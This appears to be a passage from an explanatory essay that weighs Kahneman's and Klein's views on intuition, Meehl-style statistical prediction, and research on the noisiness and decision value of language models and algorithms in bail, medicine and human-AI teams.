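In an interview he and Kahneman gave to McKinsey Quarterly, Klein was more cautious than his reputation suggests, saying that people should never act on a gut feeling without first evaluating it. But he thought that large business decisions, such as acquisitions, have enough structure for executives to learn something from their intuitions. Kahneman trusted intuition much less when a problem was close to unique. They also disagreed about checklists. Klein liked them for repetitive tasks, such as a pilot's checks before takeoff, but thought that ambiguous situations call for expertise, because someone has to judge whether the conditions on the list apply. Kahneman thought people needed checklists most in ambiguous situations, to keep them from becoming overconfident.

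Kahneman had not changed his mind by 2018. With Klein in the audience, he recommended delaying intuition and joked that his friend was "violently opposed" to the idea. He told Conversations with Tyler that chief executives rarely have intuitive expertise in the problems they face, because they have had no opportunity to acquire it. The framework he developed with Klein supports this claim, since an executive makes few acquisitions, each differs from the last, and the results take years to appear. Klein's better argument is that procedures designed to prevent errors can also suppress insights, though neither man offered evidence on how often that happens. They did agree on one of Klein's techniques, the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously and each member takes two minutes to write down why.

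Klein has since defended experts against claims about AI. In *Why Expertise Matters*, Klein, Shneiderman and colleagues (2017) named five research communities that were challenging expertise, including computer science and Kahneman's own field of heuristics and biases. In the Psychology Today column *The Difference Between Expertise and Experts* (2025), Klein wrote that the technology community had become the most vigorous challenger of the five, because it presents large language models as more competent than even skilled people in many cases. He disagreed with that claim, though he thinks AI can usefully augment experts.

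Klein's most specific criticism, in an essay that Garfield reproduces in *Lucidea's Lens*, is of a study of machine learning for heart patients in the emergency department. He objected that the doctors, unlike the model, never had the chance to learn from the data. Emergency doctors often don't find out what was wrong with a patient, let alone how the patient was doing 30 days later. He also suspected that the health records already contained the staff's expert judgments, so that the model was building on their expertise. Although the model had 16,405 variables available, its accuracy leveled off after about 20 of them, few enough to teach to doctors.

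The point about feedback comes from the 2009 paper and may explain why the doctors did badly. It doesn't show that they would match the model if they got feedback, and a hospital has to choose between the model and the doctors as they are now. The 20 variables could instead be a reason to use a formula. Goldberg's psychologists had only 11 scores to combine and still lost accuracy through inconsistency, so a short formula might do better than doctors trained to use the same 20 variables.

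### Recht's argument that formulas win almost by definition

In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), machine learning researcher Benjamin Recht explains Meehl's result without appealing to psychology. Meehl's comparisons involved only a few possible outcomes, used machine-readable data, and judged each method by its average score. Recht argues that a statistical method is bound to win under those conditions.

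To see why, sort people into groups with identical data, x. Everyone in a group must get the same prediction, p(x). Let N be the total number of people, n_x the number in group x, and q_x the fraction of that group for whom the outcome happened. If S(p, y) is the score for predicting p when the outcome is y (1 if it happened, 0 if not), then

average score = Σ (n_x / N) × [q_x S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q_x) S(p(x), 0)]

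where the sum runs over all the groups. Once the scoring rule is fixed, the best prediction for each group depends only on q_x, which is a statistic. A common choice is the Brier score, (p − y)², where lower is better. The best prediction is then q_x itself.

Suppose that 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. Predicting 0.3 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21. If a psychiatrist predicts 0.1 for half of them and 0.5 for the rest, for reasons unrelated to whether they reoffend, this noise raises the error to 0.25. But if the psychiatrist has noticed something real, and the two halves reoffend at rates of 10% and 50%, the same predictions have an error of 0.17, which is better than predicting 0.3 for everyone. Recht's setup rules this out because the psychiatrist would be using a fact that is missing from the data. Meehl replied that someone should record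 such hunches and count how often they are right.

Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of measure determines which method is best. His proof concerns the best possible rule, however, and real formulas may fall well short of it. In one of his examples, from the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on 21 factors and added up the points. Of the 68 men with 16 or more favorable factors, only one reoffended, while 19 of the 25 with fewer than five did. The formula was correct for 86% of the men it predicted would succeed on parole and 51% of those it predicted would fail. One prison psychiatrist was correct for 85% and 30%, and another for 80% and 51%. Both psychiatrists were allowed to answer "uncertain". But 21 yes-or-no factors allow more than two million combinations, and Burgess had data on only about 1,000 men. He could not look up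 the reoffense rate for each combination, so he had to hope that a simple sum would come close.

Experiments are therefore still needed to determine whether a particular formula beats a particular expert. Recht cites a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues. Of its 48 comparisons, 52% favored the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favored the clinician.

Recht concedes that statistical prediction is "never worse and often better" on the problems Meehl defined, and he thinks it useful to know which problems those are. He also notes that Meehl never wanted to do away with clinicians and considered them indispensable for open-ended questions. A fire commander's choice of plan is such a question, so Recht's argument is compatible with Klein's evidence.

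He objects to what happens when institutions force other decisions into this form. Formulas become outdated as populations change, and some medical risk scores stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. Professionals who keep deferring to formulas can lose their expertise or become complacent. And a doctor or judge with discretion may consider benefits to the person that the average score leaves out.

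The warning about staleness matches the fifth condition in the 2009 paper, and good maintenance can partly address the problem. The loss of discretion is harder to fix, because a more accurate formula would still optimize the same average. But discretion also brings noise, which Recht hardly discusses, and Recht offers no data on whether the benefits of discretion outweigh that noise.

### When simpler rules beat Meehl's models

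Gigerenzer and other researchers have challenged Meehl's statistical models with fast and frugal heuristics, rules that deliberately ignore most of the available information. One of these, "take the best", compares two options on the most valid cue and looks at the next cue only if the first doesn't separate them. According to *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)*, such heuristics have often been more accurate than the models Meehl advocated.

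Researchers proposed the heuristics as models of how people judge, but the versions they tested were written rules that give the same answer every time. That makes them algorithms in Kahneman's sense, so their success doesn't show that intuition beats formulas. A person who uses the same rule in their head can still apply it inconsistently or pick the wrong cue. The finding is closer to Dawes's result with equal weights, where a cruder formula could beat a fitted one when there were few past cases to learn from.

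## How Kahneman carried the argument over to AI

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Kahneman talked about the match at a private gathering in January 2017, which Leaf (2017) describes in *Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI*. He called Go "a game of intuition" and was impressed that a machine had acquired the kind of skill he attributed to System 1, his name for fast, automatic thinking. He also expected software to help companies judge mergers.

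Kahneman had argued since the 1950s that formulas should replace intuition, and now he admired a machine for having something like it. The formulas in Meehl's studies combined a few facts by a rule that anyone could read. AlphaGo had learned to recognize strong moves through practice, which is closer to how Klein's fire commanders learned to recognize fires. Kahneman still relied on the older research when he talked about AI. Put together from remarks he made over four years, his argument runs as follows:

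1. People are noisy and algorithms are not, so "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." He said this to a conference of economists in September 2017, in remarks published as Kahneman (2019), *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*.
2. With enough data, machine learning is more accurate than the older statistical methods and just as free of noise, he said in Clearer Thinking's *Beyond cognitive biases* (2021).
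3. When a person and a computer have roughly comparable information, the computer should have the last word (also 2021).
4. There is no reason to set limits on what AI can eventually do, even in evaluating outcomes or being wise (2017).
5. AI is "clearly" going to win against human intelligence, and "It's not even close." He said this in an interview by Adams (2021), *Daniel Kahneman*.

Meehl's line of research directly supports the claim about noise, at least for predictions from a fixed set of facts. It gives some support to the claim about the last word but has no bearing on whether AI has limits.

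### Noise-free rules and noisy language models

In 2017, Kahneman cited as evidence Goldberg's finding that a model of a judge predicts better than the judge. He concluded that people are so noisy that an algorithm can beat them even when it "does not do very well". This is right for predictions, as long as the algorithm's bias isn't large enough to cancel the gain from reducing noise.

Kahneman also applied the idea to choices, which Goldberg had not studied. He said that a program that observed someone's choices would make better choices for that person because it would be noise-free. But a choice of job or holiday can't be checked against a known right answer, as Goldberg's models could be checked against the patients' diagnoses. The program's only clear advantage is consistency, and a year later Kahneman told Conversations with Tyler that it seemed "pretty odd" to make consistency the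 only standard of rationality, since people's emotions depend on context. If someone chooses differently on two days because they want different things, a program that evens out their choices discards a real change in what they want, along with any error.

A fixed rule is "noise-free", but a large language model, the newer kind of system behind ChatGPT, usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Its answer can also change when someone rewords the question without changing the meaning. Both kinds of variation count as noise in Kahneman's sense.

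Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, separately measured the effects of rewording and repeating a question. They gave four models about 400 questions, each in seven equivalent wordings, and collected five answers to every wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, rewording changed whether the answer was correct more often than repetition did. For example, on questions about common misconceptions, two answers by Qwen-3 8B to the same wording disagreed 6.6% of the time, while answers to different wordings disagreed 17.2% of the time. Even with the models' deliberate randomness turned off, repeated runs differed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases because of small variations in how the computers carry out the calculation.

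All four were small or older models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that stronger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave nearly uniform answers to rephrased yes-or-no questions, while weaker models' answers were sometimes split almost evenly. Those questions had definite answers, and consistency seems to be harder on matters of judgment. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) had 15 models decide whether each of 138 scenarios was "covered" or "not covered", the kind of question that comes up in interpreting legal texts, and worded the question in nine ways. Models gave both verdicts in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Some of the nine versions used negations, which may have confused the models, so this is a severe test.

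Researchers now often use language models to grade text, much as Kahneman's underwriters and interviewers made their judgments. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording the instructions changed a model's verdicts more than random variation did, especially when the model had to give a rating instead of choosing between options. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored one passage 5.24 on one night and 4.48 the next. The researchers therefore took the median of five judgments, the remedy Kahneman recommended for people.

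A company can remove most of this variation by using one fixed wording and turning down the randomness, but that doesn't necessarily make the answers more accurate. If another, equally reasonable wording would have produced different verdicts, fixing the wording turns noise into bias, and nobody will notice because the answers are now consistent. A language model may still judge much better than a person, but the reason would have to be what it has learned, since Goldberg's explanation applies only to something that treats identical cases identically.

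### More data and the limits of prediction

Kahneman's main example of machine learning beating people was bail decisions. He told Clearer Thinking there was "absolutely clear evidence" that AI would do better than judges, either by jailing fewer people with no more crime or by jailing the same number with less crime. The study behind this is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). In New York City, judges deciding on bail are supposed to consider whether the defendant will fail to appear in court. The researchers trained a model on several hundred thousand past cases, using the defendant's age, criminal record and current charge. In a simulation, ranking defendants by the model's predictions reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures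 to appear.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, which makes it hard to compare the model with the judges. A judge may have jailed a man with a clean record because he threatened a witness in the courtroom, and a model that uses only the record would wrongly rate him as safe to release. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared judges who got similar mixes of cases but differed greatly in leniency. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behavior was known, and used the model to choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. The model's choices would have prevented more failures to appear in court than the stricter judges' additional jailings did.

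This clever check makes the result much more credible, but it works only for jailing additional people. The headline figures also depend on an assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The whole comparison is also a simulation, in which judges didn't have to use the model and defendants couldn't respond to it. The evidence is strong, but "absolutely clear" overstates it.

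Kahneman knew that more data would not always help, and his example was the Fragile Families challenge. As he remembered it, about 160 experts used thousands of facts about each child to try to predict events such as a family's eviction, and the best reached 57% accuracy where chance was 50%. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, who ran the challenge, had 160 teams predict six outcomes for children aged about 15 and their households, using almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families. Their 2020 paper, *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, scores the predictions by R² rather than percentage accuracy. R² is 0 for predicting the average every time and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, including eviction.

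An R² of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.22, about the same as the correlation between the later army interview and commanders' ratings. The best entries were also only slightly more accurate than a regression on four variables, three of them facts about the mother, which is worse for the claim about machine learning. A few thousand families is not much data for 13,000 variables, so the result is compatible with Kahneman's condition that there be "enough data". But it means that either sociologists had not collected enough data in 15 years, or there was no extra accuracy to gain.

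Kahneman took the second view. He thought the winner among so many teams must be at the limit of predictability. The result doesn't establish this, because another survey might have asked better questions. When his interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, made this point, Kahneman replied that the missing facts were things no survey would ever contain, such as whom the child is going out with today.

His view of predictability is hard to reconcile with his forecast that AI would win by a wide margin. In the same conversation he said that rules beat human judgment in many situations, "but never by very much." If luck decides most of what happens to a new employee, an extremely intelligent machine will predict the employee's performance only a little better than a structured interview does. Chess, his favorite example of a machine victory, is different because the board contains everything needed to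 find the best move, so programs could go on improving long after they had passed every human player. Both of Kahneman's statements can be true, but of different tasks. The wide margin applies to tasks like chess, where better reasoning keeps improving the results, while Meehl studied tasks where luck limits how accurate any prediction can be.

### Who should have the last word

After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov argued that a person and a computer playing together would be stronger than either alone. Kahneman agreed that this was true for some years, until the programs improved so much that the human partner only got in the way. He said on Conversations with Tyler in 2018 that the same was happening in dermatology, and that it was "an illusion" to think people would always be needed. His advice was "when you have a well-running program, leave it alone,"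 because a person with the right to intervene would correct some mistakes and introduce more.

Kahneman allowed one exception, similar to Meehl's broken leg. A banker could overrule the computer's approval of a loan after learning that the applicant was arrested for fraud that morning. If the computer uses a formula that adds up six scores, the banker can easily see that the arrest isn't included. It is harder to know what a model that draws on thousands of variables already accounts for, and so harder to tell a real exception from a hunch.

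In 2009, Kahneman and Klein wrote that people must supervise any formula that replaces human judgment. People can do that and still leave individual decisions to the machine, and Kahneman seems to have seen it this way. In 2018 he wanted people to validate a machine before using it. In 2021 he agreed with Greenberg that an algorithm can fail when the world changes, or when its own decisions shape the data it later learns from. If police make arrests where a program sends them, the arrests will appear to confirm the program's predictions. He answered that such errors are "detectable in principle", which is true, but someone has to look for them. If the computer makes the final decision in every case, people lose one way of noticing these errors.

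The best general evidence on who should have the final say is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It covers 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better than the people, but the combination beat both when the people were better. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and combinations did noticeably better at creating content, such as text or images.

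In most of these experiments the person saw the AI's suggestion and then gave the final answer, so they come close to testing Kahneman's claim. They support it for decisions in which the AI is already the better judge, but not as a general rule, because someone first has to find out whether the person or the AI is better at the task. People working with AI also did considerably better than people working without it, so a hospital that lets its doctors overrule a good program may be less accurate than the program alone but still more accurate than its doctors were without it.

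A randomized trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, found no such loss. Ninety-two doctors answered questions about how to manage patients' care in written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources, and about the same as GPT-4 by itself. The written cases gave the doctors and the model the same information, as Kahneman's condition requires, but a doctor treating a patient in person would know more than the model.

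Kahneman did not expect people to accept AI's authority easily. He told Adams that an AI's mistake "looks completely foolish to humans, or almost evil." He thought self-driving cars would have to be far safer than human drivers before the public tolerated them.

### His reply on biased algorithms

Critics object that algorithms used in courts and policing reproduce racial bias on a large scale. Kahneman answered in his 2022 interview with Frueh that people are biased too, but the noise in their judgments hides their bias. An algorithm's bias is visible because no noise hides it, and it is easier to correct. He added that algorithms learn their biases from people. A program that predicts crime will be "grossly racially biased" if its designers measure crime by arrests and the police arrest Black people disproportionately. If the designers define the problem properly, he said, the algorithm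 "is not going to invent biases."

The reply is strongest when it compares algorithms with judges. An auditor can test an algorithm on thousands of pairs of cases that differ only in the defendant's race, but no judge would work through that many. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that their bail model could reduce both crime and racial disparities in jailing at the same time.

But an algorithm's consistency makes it easy to see what it does without showing whether it is right. Measuring bias requires the true outcomes, and in Kahneman's own example the recorded outcomes are the problem, so an auditor who checks the program against arrests will find it accurate. Defining the problem properly does not prevent every bias either. A year earlier, Kahneman had told Clearer Thinking about face recognition systems that work better on white people than on Black people. Their task is well defined,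 but they were trained on fewer Black faces, and the remedy is more data. He believed that designers could control both kinds of bias, which is plausible, although it depends on an institution that wants to look for them.

### Why he set no limits on AI

Kahneman's claim that AI has no limits rests on two premises unrelated to Meehl's work. The first is that the brain is itself a computer. In 2017 he said, roughly, "It's made of meat, but it's a computer," and added that "there is no magic there." The second is that progress kept beating forecasts. He said people had expected AI to need ten years to win at Go, and it took a small fraction of that. Since deep learning had taken off only eight years earlier, he thought it was too early to set limits.

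If the brain is a computer, some machine could in principle do whatever a brain does. That doesn't show that the methods of 2017 would be enough, or when a machine would succeed. The record of beaten forecasts is better evidence about timing, but relying on it means extrapolating a trend, which Kahneman was usually wary of doing. In the interview with Adams, he said that he had "learned never to make forecasts", then moments later predicted that AI would win.

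Kahneman saw no reason why evaluation, deciding how good or bad an outcome is, should remain a human task, as some of the conference's speakers had suggested. He again argued that people are noisy. He also told the economists about a novelist who was planning a love triangle between two people and a robot, and who had asked how the robot would differ. Kahneman answered that it would reason better about statistics, have more emotional intelligence and be wiser. By wisdom he meant broad framing, which is not taking too narrow a view of a problem. This is only part of what people usually mean by the word, and it seems easy to give a machine. He gave a more concrete reason for the robot's emotional intelligence, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Erik Brynjolfsson interviews Daniel Kahneman* (2018), which was that all robots learn what any one of them learns, so their experience would accumulate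 far faster than any person's.

Kahneman refused to set limits on what AI could eventually do, but he was more cautious about the AI of his own time. In 2018 he told Conversations with Tyler that nobody would claim that even the most sophisticated programs understood what they were talking about. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared deep learning to System 1, because it matched patterns and anticipated what came next but could not reason or grasp causes or meaning. He said that translation programs did a very good job without knowing what they were talking about, and that a machine needed a million examples to learn what a child could learn from two or three. Until someone solved these problems, he said, the results would be "marvelous and very exciting, but limited."

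By late 2026 that refusal looks sound. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the evaluation organization METR, reports that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. Progress in evaluation has been slower. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the tests that AI models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.
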